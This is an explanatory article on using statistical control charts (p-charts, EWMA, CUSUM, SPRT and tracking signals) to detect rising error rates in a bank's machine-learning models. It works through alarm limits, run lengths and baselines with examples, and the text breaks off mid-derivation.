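# Control charts for monitoring machine-learning models in production

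## What does it mean to put a model's errors on a control chart?

A control chart plots a measured quantity over time, with limits that the quantity should rarely cross as long as the process behind it stays the same. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the first one in 1924 for the manufacture of telephone equipment, and factories and hospitals still use charts of his design. The same kind of chart can track a machine-learning model's errors after its release. The model is also a process that produces predictions day after day, and some share of them are wrong, much as some share of a factory's telephones are defective.

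Suppose a bank has a model that predicts, for 200 borrowers each day, whether the borrower will miss a payment within the next 90 days. The bank uses the predictions only to decide how much money to hold in reserve, so they don't affect who pays. Once the 90 days are over, the bank can score each prediction 0 if it was right and 1 if it was wrong. These scores, in the order in which the model made the predictions, are the model's error stream. For a regression model, which predicts a number instead of a class, the error stream consists of the signed or absolute differences between forecast and outcome.

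*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (Ross, Adams and colleagues, 2012) treats each prediction as a Bernoulli draw, like the toss of a biased coin, with probability p of being wrong. Monitoring the model then means looking for a rise in p. The calculation uses nothing from inside the model, so the method works equally well with a decision tree or a neural network.

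The order of a model's errors matters as well as their total. Shewhart (1939), in *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control*, took 204 measurements of electrical insulation and averaged them in groups of four. When he charted them in order of manufacture, several averages fell outside the control limits, and further research found causes that the engineers could remove. When he charted the same numbers in the order they were drawn from a bowl of mixed chips, no average fell outside the limits. A model's accuracy over a whole quarter doesn't show the order of its errors, because it is the same whether they were spread over three months or crowded into the last week.

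### Ordinary variation and special causes

Suppose that the bank's model is wrong 10% of the time and that nothing about the model or the borrowers changes. A batch of 200 predictions will contain 20 errors on average, but seldom exactly 20. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the observed error rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.1 × 0.9/200) ≈ 0.021,

or about 2.1 percentage points. A day with 8% or 12% errors is nothing unusual.

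A fixed accuracy threshold does not adjust for this. If the bank raises an alert whenever accuracy drops below 88%, the unchanged model will trigger one about one day in seven. With 2,000 predictions a day, it would trigger one roughly one day in 600. A fixed threshold can also miss a large change. If a model is normally wrong 2% of the time, a day with 4% errors among 2,000 predictions is more than six standard deviations above the usual rate, but accuracy is still 96%, so there is no alert.

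Manufacturers had the same difficulty. Shewhart's *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931) tracks two types of apparatus over twelve months, each with an average of about 1% defective. Inspectors found 3 defective items among 99 of type B in February and 15 among 498 of type A in May. Both fractions are 3.0%, but only the type A result was a sign of trouble under Shewhart's limits. The upper limit, three standard deviations above the average, is lower for larger samples. It is about 2.5% for 498 items and 3.9% for 99.

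The idea behind such limits is that some variation belongs to the process itself. Shewhart asked the reader to write the letter *a* several times and try to make each one the same. The letters differ because paper, pencil and hand all vary a little, but they stay within a range that is recognisably one person's. He called a phenomenon controlled when we can use past experience to predict, at least within limits, how it will vary in future. He attributed that steady variation to chance causes, and any variation beyond it to assignable causes, which someone could find and remove. ASTM (2021), a standards organisation, also uses the more familiar names common causes and special causes.

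For the bank's model, ordinary variation comes from which borrowers happen to fall ill or lose a job in a given week. A special cause might be a recession, or a software update that records monthly income in a field meant for yearly income. The line between the two is partly economic. In 1939 Shewhart defined an assignable cause, his term for a special cause, as one that an experiment can find without costing more than the discovery is worth, so a cause may qualify one year and not the next.

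Shewhart held that only experience, not statistical theory, could show whether a point outside the limits really leads to a cause. His evidence came from about thirty items of telephone equipment, produced in lots running into the millions each year. In 1923–24 their quality was 68% in control by his criterion, and 1.4% of the items were defective. As engineers traced and removed the causes behind the outlying points, the percentage in control rose to 84% by late 1926 and the percentage defective fell to 0.8%. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of that gain the charts produced, but it is at least what one would expect if most of the outlying points had real causes.

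### Limits, false alarms and delay

A control chart uses data from two periods. In the baseline period, or Phase I, the analyst studies past observations, sets aside those with a known special cause, and estimates how the stream behaves when nothing is wrong. A stream that keeps behaving this way is in control. In the monitoring period, or Phase II, the analyst plots new points as they arrive, and a point beyond a control limit raises an alarm. Most research concerns the monitoring period, although Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, argue that people learn most about a process during the baseline period.

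A model can be in control and still perform badly. If it was wrong 30% of the time in the baseline period and is still wrong 30% of the time, it is in control. Whether a 30% error rate is acceptable is a separate question to settle before setting up the chart.

Shewhart usually placed his limits three standard deviations from the mean. For the bank's batches of 200, this puts the upper limit at about 16.4%, so a batch with 33 or more errors raises an alarm. An alarm when the model hasn't changed is a false alarm, and the time between a real change and the alarm is the detection delay. Engineers summarise both with the average run length (ARL), the mean number of observations or batches until an alarm. ARL0 is its value when nothing has changed and ARL1 is its value after a change, so a good chart has a long ARL0 and a short ARL1.

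ARL0 is easy to work out when batches are independent and each has the same probability α of a false alarm. Let A be the mean number of batches up to and including the first false alarm. The first batch always counts, and with probability 1 − α it raises no alarm and the wait starts again. So A = 1 + (1 − α)A, which gives A = 1/α. A normally distributed quantity falls outside three-standard-deviation limits with probability 0.0027, or about 1 in 370, so ARL0 is about 370. The online text *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* (statistical process control) gives the same figure.

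Even when the average wait for a false alarm is 370 batches, many false alarms come much earlier. The wait follows a geometric distribution, so about 24% of unchanged processes will produce a false alarm within the first 100 batches, and half will do so within about 256. An average of 370 batches is about a year if the batches are daily, but little more than two weeks if they are hourly. The shortcut 1/α for calculating the average does not work for charts that carry evidence over from one batch to the next, because their successive values are not independent.

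Raising the limit reduces false alarms but delays the detection of a real increase in errors. The table shows this tradeoff for the bank's chart, using only an upper limit and run lengths calculated from the binomial distribution.

| Alarm raised at | ARL0 (error rate stays at 10%) | ARL1 (rises to 12%) | ARL1 (rises to 15%) | ARL1 (rises to 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 errors (beyond 2 standard deviations) | 37 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
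| 33 errors (beyond 3 standard deviations) | 343 | 27 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

With the tighter limit, the bank would detect a small rise in the error rate, from 10% to 12%, in about six days instead of 27, but it would get a false alarm about every five weeks instead of about once a year. If the error rate doubles, the tighter limit makes almost no difference, because either chart will usually signal on the first batch.

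Which row is better depends on how much harm false alarms and missed alarms would do. Most research uses an ARL0 of 200 or 370, but Zwetsloot and colleagues advise choosing it for each application by weighing those harms against each other. They cite a study of mosquitoes linked to dengue fever that set the average time between false signals at ten years. For the bank, a false alarm might waste an analyst's day or lead to a needless retraining, and a missed one might leave its reserves too small.

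These calculations leave out the time the bank waits for outcomes. Ross and colleagues assume, as is usual in research on data streams, that the true class arrives immediately after the prediction, but the bank has to wait 90 days for it. If the bank's error rate jumps to 15% today, the alarm at 33 errors will take 3.3 batches on average. The outcomes for the first of those batches won't arrive for 90 days, so the bank will learn of the problem after about 93 days. This wait is called the label delay (a label is the true outcome), and here it makes the choice between the two limits almost irrelevant.

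Charting a model's errors requires labels. An alternative is to chart something that needs no labels, such as the distribution of the model's inputs. However, the shifts found this way do not always affect the model's performance, according to the review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025).

### Which changes raise the error rate?

In machine learning, drift means that the data a model receives no longer resemble the data it was trained on. Several things can change, and they affect the error stream in different ways.

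Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. For simplicity, suppose the bank's model predicts that everyone will pay, so its errors are exactly the missed payments. Half the borrowers are salaried and half are self-employed, and 10% of each group miss a payment. If the missed-payment rate rises to 20% among the self-employed, the model's error rate rises to 15%. But if it rises to 15% among the self-employed and falls to 5% among the salaried, the error rate stays at 10% even though the relation between job and payment has changed for every borrower.

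Input drift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs, whether or not the relation between inputs and outcomes also changes. Suppose 5% of salaried borrowers and 15% of self-employed borrowers miss a payment, and these rates stay fixed. A model that predicts every borrower will pay is wrong 10% of the time when the two groups are the same size. Its error rate rises to 13% if the self-employed grow to 80% of borrowers, and falls to 7% if the salaried do. In the second case, a chart that tracks the inputs could raise an alarm even though the model has become more accurate.

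A change in class frequencies means that one outcome becomes more or less common. This can change a model's error rate even if the model performs as before within each class. For example, suppose a model fails to flag 55% of the borrowers who will miss a payment and wrongly flags 5% of those who will not. When 10% of borrowers miss a payment, its error rate is 0.10 × 0.55 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 10%. When 20% do, the rate is 15%. The error rate would not have changed if the model had been equally accurate for both classes.

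Any of the three may raise the error rate, but none has to. They also overlap. If missed payments become more common while the borrowers who miss them and those who don't each look the same as before, then by Bayes' rule the relation between inputs and outcome has changed too. An alarm from the error stream is therefore evidence that the model is wrong more often, but finding out why takes further work.

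Researchers disagree about how much concept drift matters when it leaves the error rate unchanged. Ross and colleagues considered such drift very rare, and not a priority when it does occur, because performance has not suffered. Wu and Apley (2025), in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, argue that error-based methods often miss such drift and that this is a real weakness. Ross and colleagues' view is reasonable for someone who cares only about the overall number of mistakes, but less so for the bank in the example, whose self-employed customers have become 50% more likely to miss a payment.

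### One method under two names

Quality engineers and machine-learning researchers developed change detection largely separately. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that both groups use under different names. It adds up evidence of a change until the total passes a limit. Page introduced the procedure in 1954, and Hinkley studied it in 1971. Quality engineers call it the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart and often cite Page but not Hinkley. Researchers who study concept drift call it the "Page-Hinkley test", and a 2023 review listed it among the ten most popular methods for detecting drift. The two fields write the formula differently, but the versions are mathematically equivalent.

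Quality engineers and drift researchers use control charts differently, mainly in their choice of baseline. Quality engineers compare new observations with a target or with an average from the baseline period. Franck and colleagues report that drift researchers mostly use the average of all observations so far, including the current one. After a change, that average moves towards the new level, so the evidence of the change gets weaker the longer it goes unnoticed.

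The fields have also treated false alarms differently. Engineers normally set the limit to obtain a chosen ARL0. Drift detectors are usually used to trigger retraining, and when Ross and colleagues surveyed them in 2012, most offered no way to control the false positive rate. They gave the example of a detector that reports five changes in 500 observations. If it averages one false alarm every 100 observations, there may have been no change at all, but if it averages one every 5,000, the changes are probably real.

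## Which charts are used, and how does each one work?

Control charts differ mainly in how much past data goes into each plotted point. A p-chart uses one batch at a time. An EWMA chart averages all past observations but gives older ones less weight, and a CUSUM chart adds up evidence of a shift until the total reaches a limit or falls back to zero. To compare them, suppose the error rate of the bank's model rises overnight from 10% to 15% and stays there. The bank still makes 200 predictions a day, the errors are independent, and the baseline rate of 10% is known exactly. The run lengths here exclude the 90-day wait for outcomes because it delays every chart equally.

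### The p-chart

The bank's daily chart is a p-chart, Shewhart's design for proportions. Its limits are

p₀ ± 3√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p₀ is the baseline error rate and n is the number of predictions in the batch. For batches of 200 they are 3.6% and 16.4%, so 7 or fewer errors raise an alarm as well as 33 or more. An alarm on the low side may be good news, but it may also mean that someone has started to record "paid" for every borrower with an incomplete file. The lower limit is above zero only if n is greater than 9(1 − p₀)/p₀, which is 81 predictions at an error rate of 10% and 891 at 1%.

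The binomial distribution gives a 0.29% chance of 33 or more errors in a batch before the change and about a 30% chance after it. The chart takes an average of 3.3 batches, or 660 predictions, to signal the change, but about one time in six it will not have signaled after five days.

The main weakness of the p-chart is that each point uses data from only one batch. Suppose the first three days after the change bring 31, 32 and 30 errors. None reaches 33, so there is no alarm. Yet the total, 93 errors in 600 predictions, is 4.5 standard deviations above the baseline rate. Engineers sometimes add rules that respond to patterns such as a long run of points on the same side of the centre line. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* warns that these rules also shorten ARL0 dramatically.

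Batch size also affects the wait, and a chart with batches of 200 detects the change sooner than one with batches of 20 or 2,000. With batches of 20, the alarm comes at 7 errors, which has a probability of only 2.2% per batch after the change, so the average wait is about 900 predictions. With batches of 2,000, the first batch after the change will almost certainly raise an alarm, but the bank has to wait for all 2,000 outcomes.

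Very large batches can make the limits too narrow. At 100,000 predictions a day, the upper limit would be 10.3%, and ordinary differences between weekdays and weekends could repeatedly push the error rate above it, because the binomial formula accounts only for random variation within a batch. An individuals chart instead bases its limits on the variation between batches.

### The individuals chart for monthly metrics

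Some measures of a model's performance, such as the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), have no binomial formula. For the bank, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who missed a payment had received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who paid. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes measures like the AUC from those that average a loss over single predictions, such as the mean squared error. An analyst can chart the losses one by one, but has to group predictions into batches to calculate an AUC and chart one value per batch.

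If the bank calculates an AUC each month, it can plot the values on an individuals chart. The analyst takes the average of the baseline values, x̄, and the average absolute difference between neighbouring months, called the average moving range, MR. The limits are

x̄ ± 2.66 × MR.

The factor 2.66 is 3/1.128, because two independent draws from a normal distribution differ by 1.128 standard deviations on average. A second chart plots the moving ranges, with an upper limit of 3.267 × MR, and can show that the metric has become more erratic. Differences between neighbouring values are useful because a slow trend during the baseline period inflates the ordinary standard deviation but has little effect on them.

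Suppose the AUC averaged 0.810 over the baseline months and the average moving range was 0.010. The limits are then 0.783 and 0.837, and a change of more than 0.033 from one month to the next also raises an alarm.

With one point a month, this chart is very slow to detect changes. The estimated standard deviation is 0.010/1.128, or about 0.009. For normally distributed values, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average wait of 44 points after a shift of one standard deviation and 6.3 points after a shift of two. The bank would therefore wait more than three and a half years on average to detect a fall in AUC from 0.810 to 0.801, and about six months to detect a fall to 0.792. The average wait for a false alarm is 370 months, or 31 years, far longer than most models stay in use.

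Narrower limits make more sense for monthly data. With limits at two standard deviations (1.77 × MR), false alarms come every 22 months on average, and the wait for an alarm after the AUC falls to 0.801 drops to about six months. The analyst should also avoid calculating each month's AUC from a rolling three-month window, because neighbouring values would share most of their data, making the moving ranges too small and the limits too narrow.

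### The EWMA chart and its memory

Roberts introduced the EWMA chart in 1959 as the "geometric moving average" chart, according to the course notes *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*. It starts at the baseline rate, Z₀ = p₀, and after each new observation Xₜ the analyst calculates

Zₜ = (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁ + λXₜ.

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1 and is the weight of the newest observation. The one before it has weight λ(1 − λ), the one before that λ(1 − λ)², and so on. If single observations have standard deviation σ, then Zₜ has standard deviation

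σ√[λ/(2 − λ) × (1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ)].

The last factor soon approaches 1, so it matters only at the start. The chart raises an alarm when Zₜ is more than L of these standard deviations above p₀. The analyst chooses L, usually close to 3, together with λ to get the desired ARL0.

For the bank's daily error rates, σ is 0.0212. With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation of Z settles at a third of σ, or 0.0071, so with L = 3 the upper limit is 12.1%. Suppose there are 29, 32 and 27 errors on the first three days after the change, giving error rates of 14.5%, 16% and 13.5%. If Z was at 10% before the change, it rises to 10.9%, then 11.9%, then 12.2%. The chart raises an alarm on the third day, while the p-chart would not have raised one on any of the three days.

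Averaging helps the EWMA chart detect small lasting changes, but it can hide a short one. If a broken data feed doubles the error rate to 20% for a single day, Z rises from 10% to 12% and then falls back without an alarm. The p-chart would signal on that day. The EWMA chart also has some inertia, because if Z is below the baseline when errors increase, it must first rise back to the baseline.

An analyst can also apply the EWMA formula to single predictions, with X equal to 0 or 1, but then needs to choose λ more carefully. The standard deviation of one prediction is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, fourteen times that of a daily average. In the long run, Z has the same variance as a plain average of the last (2 − λ)/λ observations. The table shows the effect for a rise from 10% to 15%.

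| λ | Plain average with the same variability | Standard deviation of Z | Size of the rise, in standard deviations | Predictions until Z has covered half the rise, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 predictions | 0.100 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 39 predictions | 0.048 | 1.0 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 199 predictions | 0.021 | 2.4 | 69 |
| 0.002 | 999 predictions | 0.009 | 5.3 | 346 |

With λ = 0.2, the chart amounts to an average over about nine predictions, which is too few to tell a 10% error rate from a 15% one. If L = 3, the limit is 0.40, and two errors in a row cross it by raising Z from 0.10 to 0.28 and then to 0.424. With λ = 0.01, the chart behaves much like a p-chart with batches of 200, except that it updates after every prediction. A still smaller λ separates the two rates clearly but needs hundreds of predictions to respond.

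Ross and colleagues nevertheless used λ = 0.2 on single predictions, citing the usual recommendation of 0.1 to 0.3. They tested values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on simulated streams and found almost no difference. On one type of stream, the classifier's accuracy over the whole run was 91%, 90% and 89%. But the two classes in these streams swapped places at the change point, so a classifier that had been mostly right became mostly wrong, and almost any λ will detect such a large change. The result is little help in choosing λ to detect a rise of five percentage points in the error rate, for which a much smaller value is better.

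### The Bernoulli CUSUM

A CUSUM chart requires the analyst to say in advance which error rate would be worrying. Call it p₁; for the bank it is 15%. Each prediction then adds the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of that result if the error rate is p₁ divided by its probability if the rate is p₀. An error adds

ln(p₁/p₀) = ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.405,

and a correct prediction adds

ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) = ln(0.85/0.90) = −0.057.

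Whenever the sum would become negative, the analyst sets it back to zero. The alarm comes when it reaches a limit h. A short sequence shows how this works:

| Prediction | Result | Change | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | −0.057 | 0 (reset) |
| 2 | wrong | +0.405 | 0.405 |
| 3 | correct | −0.057 | 0.348 |
| 4 | correct | −0.057 | 0.291 |
| 5 | wrong | +0.405 | 0.696 |
| 6 | wrong | +0.405 | 1.101 |
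| 7 | correct | −0.057 | 1.044 |

About seven correct predictions cancel one error, so the sum tends to rise when the error rate is above 12.4% and fall when it is below. Because the sum resets at zero, a long period of good performance can't push it so low that it hides a later deterioration.

With h = 6.5, the chart has about the same false-alarm rate as the bank's p-chart, roughly one per 69,000 predictions. When the sum reaches 6.5, the observations since the last reset are about 665 times as probable under a 15% error rate as under a 10% one. The next table compares the two charts by the average number of predictions until an alarm. The CUSUM figures are approximations that treat the sum as a continuous random walk and assume it is at zero when the error rate changes.

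| True error rate | p-chart, batches of 200 | Bernoulli CUSUM, h = 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 69,000 | 69,000 |
| 12% | 5,400 | 2,700 |
| 15% | 660 | 460 |
| 20% | 220 | 180 |

The CUSUM detects the rise to 15% about a day sooner and the smaller rise to 12% about two weeks sooner, even though the analyst tuned it for 15%. This is partly because it doesn't have to wait for the end of a batch. *A general approach to modeling CUSUM charts for a proportion* distinguishes this Bernoulli CUSUM, which adds a point after every item, from a binomial CUSUM, which accumulates the error counts of whole batches. If the bank receives all of a day's outcomes at once, it can still process them one by one in the order of the predictions, but it will learn of an alarm only when the outcomes arrive.

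After an alarm, the analyst can roughly estimate when the change began by finding the last time the sum was zero. The estimate can be far off. In a simulated example in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the process mean shifted after the seventh observation and the CUSUM gave its alarm at the twelfth, but the sum was last zero at the first observation.

If the bank retrains the model after an alarm, it can start the new CUSUM at h/2 instead of zero to find out sooner whether the repair worked. Lucas and Crosier proposed this head start in 1982. For a chart of normally distributed measurements, it cut the average wait for an alarm from 10.4 observations to 6.35 after a shift of one standard deviation, while ARL0 fell only from 465 to 430.

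The CUSUM is more sensitive than the p-chart to small errors in the baseline, p₀, because it accumulates any persistent difference from p₀, whatever the cause. This is also why it detects small shifts well. If the model's true error rate had always been 12% but the analyst set p₀ to 10%, the CUSUM would raise an alarm about every 2,700 predictions even though nothing had changed.

### Repeating a sequential test

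The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Abraham Wald published in the 1940s, uses the same sum as the CUSUM but has two limits and no reset at zero. The analyst chooses α, the acceptable probability of a false alarm in one test, and β, the acceptable probability of missing a rise to p₁. Wald's approximate limits are

ln((1 − β)/α) above and ln(β/(1 − α)) below.

With α = 0.01 and β = 0.10, the upper limit is 4.50 and the lower limit is −2.29. If the sum reaches the upper limit, the analyst concludes that the error rate has risen. If the sum reaches the lower limit, the analyst concludes that the error rate has not risen and starts a new test from zero. While the sum is between the limits, the test continues.

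The 1% applies to each test, not to the whole period of monitoring. While the bank's error rate stays at 10%, a test lasts about 200 predictions on average, so there is a false alarm about every 20,000 predictions. A second weakness is that the sum can be well below zero when a change happens. From just above −2.29, it takes about 190 predictions at the new error rate to get back to zero. The CUSUM avoids this problem because it is in effect an SPRT with its lower limit at zero, repeated until a test reaches the upper limit.

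The SPRT is more attractive when people must check the predictions by hand. *The SPRT chart for monitoring a proportion* (1998) describes a chart that runs a complete test at each sampling point, for use when an inspector can record each result before checking the next item. For example, someone auditing a model that sorts documents could check randomly selected documents one at a time each week and stop as soon as the evidence was clear in either direction. They would need far fewer checks in a week when the model did very badly than in a borderline week.

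### Charting the errors of a regression model

Suppose the bank has a second model, which forecasts how much cash its machines will pay out each day. Each error is the actual amount minus the forecast. The errors are usually easier to chart than the withdrawals, which rise before weekends and holidays. If the model has captured those patterns, the errors don't contain them. *Statistical monitoring of European cross-border physical electricity flows* (2023) gives this reason for charting forecast errors, noting that trends, seasons and dependence over time can all impair a chart of the raw data.

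The analyst can chart the signed errors, their absolute values or their squares, and the choice determines which changes are visible. Signed errors show bias, a tendency to forecast too low or too high. If forecasts become less precise but remain right on average, positive and negative errors still cancel, so the average signed error doesn't change. Average absolute and squared errors increase with either bias or a loss of precision. For normally distributed errors, the average of each quantity shifts by the following amounts, measured in that quantity's baseline standard deviations.

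| Change in the forecast errors | Signed | Absolute | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of half a standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 50% larger standard deviation, no bias | 0 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

An analyst who charts only absolute errors will be slow to notice a moderate bias. Squared errors respond most to a loss of precision, but a single large error can dominate them. Absolute and squared errors also have skewed distributions, which makes false alarms more frequent under the usual three-standard-deviation limit. On a chart of single observations, this limit would produce a false alarm about once in 109 absolute errors and once in 45 squared errors, instead of once in 370.

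*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* presents a method from Hawkins (1981) that deals with the skewness by taking the square root of the absolute standardised error. After rescaling, the result is close to normally distributed. When the process standard deviation rose by 50%, a CUSUM of this quantity took 19 observations on average to raise an alarm, and an EWMA chart took 20. An individuals chart with the same ARL0, about 251, took 103.

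Hawkins later recommended running a CUSUM of the signed errors beside the CUSUM for spread. For signed errors, the analyst first standardises each one by subtracting the baseline mean and dividing by the baseline standard deviation, which gives y. The upper sum is then

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k),

with a matching sum for downward shifts. The allowance k is half the shift the analyst wants to detect, in standard deviations. Two charts are needed because a large bias also makes the errors larger in absolute terms. The chapter gives an example with the diameters of holes in surgical tables. The spread chart crossed its limit at the tenth hole and was back inside by the twelfth, while the chart of signed deviations crossed at the ninth and stayed out. The holes had become larger on average, and their spread had probably not changed.

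A single chart can detect bias, loss of precision or both if the cause doesn't matter at first. The study of electricity flows subtracts the baseline average from each forecast error, squares the result and runs a CUSUM on the squares. Going by the figures above, this chart will detect a small bias more slowly than a chart of signed errors. *Online detection of forecast model inadequacies using forecast errors* (Grundy, Killick and Svetunkov, 2025) also uses forecast errors to detect, as data arrive, when a forecasting model has become inadequate.

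### Tracking signals, the forecasters' version

Charting a model's errors is much older than machine learning. Companies that used simple formulas to forecast demand for thousands of stock items needed a way to find the forecasts that had gone wrong. *The Use of Cumulative Sum (Cusum) Techniques*, an early paper on sales forecasting, proposed using the CUSUM to detect when customer demand had changed and when a forecasting system was no longer adequate. Other forecasters developed what they called tracking signals.

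A tracking signal divides accumulated bias by the typical size of an error. *CUSUM vs Smoothed-Error Forecast Monitoring Schemes* (Gardner, 1985) compares two versions. The one associated with Robert Brown's work divides the running sum of signed errors by a smoothed mean absolute error. D. W. Trigg's 1964 version replaces the running sum with an exponentially weighted average of the signed errors. This makes it an EWMA chart of bias whose scale adjusts to the typical error size. Its absolute value lies between 0, when positive and negative errors balance, and 1, when all errors have the same sign. The teaching notes *Monitoring and Revising Forecasts* suggest an alarm above 0.5 for a smoothing constant of 0.1, or above 0.74 for 0.2.

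Gardner simulated 1,000 series with a sudden step in demand and set both signals, the running sum and Trigg's, to give a false alarm every 100 periods on average. The forecasts came from exponential smoothing, which moves the forecast by a fixed fraction of each error. With a fraction of 0.3 and a constant of 0.1 in the signals, the running sum took 8.1 periods to detect a step of one standard deviation, and Trigg's signal took 40.6. For a step of three standard deviations, they took nearly the same time (2.4 and 2.2 periods).

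The same reason applies to machine-learning models that retrain themselves. After a step in demand, the forecasts move towards the new level and the errors shrink, so an average that gives old errors less and less weight may return to normal before it reaches its limit, while the running sum keeps them. Each error moves the forecast by 0.3 times its size, so by the time the forecast has risen by the full step d, the errors add up to d/0.3, or about 3.3 times the step.

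Brown's running sum often gives false alarms when used on a model that doesn't update. If the errors are independent and unbiased with standard deviation σ, the sum after t forecasts has standard deviation σ√t, which grows without bound. Gardner's limits correspond to sums of about 3σ to 5σ, so the sum would often cross them within a few dozen forecasts even if the model's performance hadn't changed. Page's CUSUM avoids this unbounded growth through the allowance k and the reset at zero.

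*The performance of tracking signals and control charts in process monitoring* also studied errors from exponential smoothing but reached a different ranking. It compared methods by the probability of detecting a step early instead of by the average wait, and an individuals chart did best for steps of every size. This is compatible with Gardner's result. When forecasts adapt, the error is largest immediately after the step, so a chart of single errors is most likely to detect the step then. If it doesn't, the wait can be very long.

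Detecting errors quickly doesn't guarantee better forecasts. In *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, Katz (2026) used a tracking signal to decide when to search for a new type of forecasting model, and tested it on 47,982 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition. The tracking signal did as well as a full search at every review. But a fixed schedule with the same number of searches, nine per series, did equally well at every forecast horizon, so using alarms to time the searches didn't improve the forecasts. Any alarm would have had little room to improve accuracy on these series, because changing the type of model made little difference.

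### Which chart suits which change?

Few charts detect large, sudden changes better than a p-chart or individuals chart, but both are poor choices for small, lasting ones. The run lengths below, from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, are for single, normally distributed observations.

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Individuals chart | EWMA, λ = 0.4 | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | CUSUM, k = 0.5 |
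|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 58 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The CUSUM and the EWMA chart with λ = 0.2 are nearly interchangeable, so the choice is mostly a matter of convenience. An EWMA chart shows a current error rate that anyone can read, while a CUSUM is more clearly tied to a specific rate the user wants to detect. Both detect shifts smaller than two standard deviations much faster than the individuals chart. For shifts of three standard deviations or more, the individuals chart is faster by less than one observation, which matters little if observations arrive every minute but more if each point is a month of data.

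Many engineers run a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM together to detect both large and small shifts, but their false alarms add up. If the two charts in the table were independent, the combined ARL0 would be 1/(1/370 + 1/465), or about 206, so both need somewhat wider limits.

Charts that accumulate evidence are also better suited to gradual changes. *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) describes detecting slow shifts and trends as the main use of the CUSUM. Suppose the bank's error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a day. The daily EWMA with λ = 0.2 lags about four days behind this trend, so its average value reaches the 12.1% limit around day 25, though random variation will often push it over the limit sooner. The true error rate stays below the p-chart's 16.4% limit for 64 days, so an alarm before then requires an unusually bad day.

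Ross and colleagues tested their EWMA chart on a gradual change in which the two classes swapped places over 100 observations. On one of their two data sets, the two classifiers reached 86% and 82% accuracy with the EWMA chart, while both reached 87% with a method that compares the current classifier with one trained only on recent data. On the other data set, the methods were within one or two percentage points of each other. A complete reversal within 100 predictions is still fast for the bank, whose borrowers' behaviour might shift over a year. For changes that slow, the choice of chart may matter less than whether the baseline stays fixed.

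## How are control limits set, and when do they fail?

The run lengths above assume that the bank knows its model's baseline error rate is exactly 10%, and that the errors are independent. In practice, an analyst has to estimate the baseline from past errors, and errors often come in clusters. Either problem can cause a chart designed for one false alarm a year to give one every week or two, even when every label arrives.

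### Which errors belong in the baseline?

A model's error rate on its training data is a poor baseline because the model was fitted to those cases and will usually do worse on new ones. Suppose the bank's model is wrong on 7% of its training cases but on 10% of new borrowers. If the analyst sets p₀ to 7%, the p-chart for batches of 200 raises an alarm at 25 errors. The model will reach that number about one day in seven, even if its performance hasn't changed.

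For charts of a fitted model's errors, Zwetsloot and colleagues advise splitting the baseline data in time order. The analyst fits the model on the first part, then sets the limits from its one-step-ahead forecast errors on the held-out second part. Limits set this way can still be wrong if the bank cleaned its historical records more carefully than its live ones, or has since started lending in a new region. Errors from live use are better, but they take time to collect. A baseline of 60 live days takes the bank 150 days, because the last outcomes arrive 90 days after the last predictions. Until then, the bank can use provisional limits from the held-out data.

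The analyst then plots the baseline data on a chart and looks for the cause of any point outside the limits. Suppose a faulty data feed doubled the error rate to 20% on five of the 60 days. If those days stay in the baseline, the estimate of p₀ is 10.8% and the alarm threshold rises from 33 errors to 35. Detecting a rise in the error rate to 15% then takes an average of 5.4 days instead of 3.3.

Deleting every outlying point without finding a cause is a mistake. Some of these points will be false alarms, and removing valid data biases the estimate. Zwetsloot and colleagues also warn against transforming baseline data to look more normal before checking its stability, because the transformation can hide outliers that point to a problem.

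### From a chosen ARL0 to a limit

For a p-chart, the analyst can read the limit from the binomial distribution. EWMA and CUSUM charts combine each observation with earlier ones, so there is usually no simple formula for the limit, and the analyst has to search for it.

An analyst can set a control limit by simulation. The analyst picks a trial limit, generates a stream of random errors at the baseline rate, and counts the predictions until the chart raises an alarm. The average count over many streams estimates ARL0, the average run length before a false alarm. If it is too short, the analyst raises the limit and tries again. The standard deviation of run lengths is about equal to their mean, so 10,000 streams give a standard error of about 1% of the mean. For a regression model, the analyst can draw the simulated errors at random from the baseline errors to avoid assuming a normal distribution.

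The other way is to treat the chart as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. Take a very small CUSUM in which each error adds 2, each correct prediction subtracts 1, and the sum never goes below zero. The error rate is 10% and the alarm comes at 4. Let Aᵢ be the average number of predictions until an alarm when the sum is i. Then

A₀ = 1 + 0.1A₂ + 0.9A₀

A₁ = 1 + 0.1A₃ + 0.9A₀

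A₂ = 1 + 0.9A₁

A₃ = 1 + 0.9A₂.

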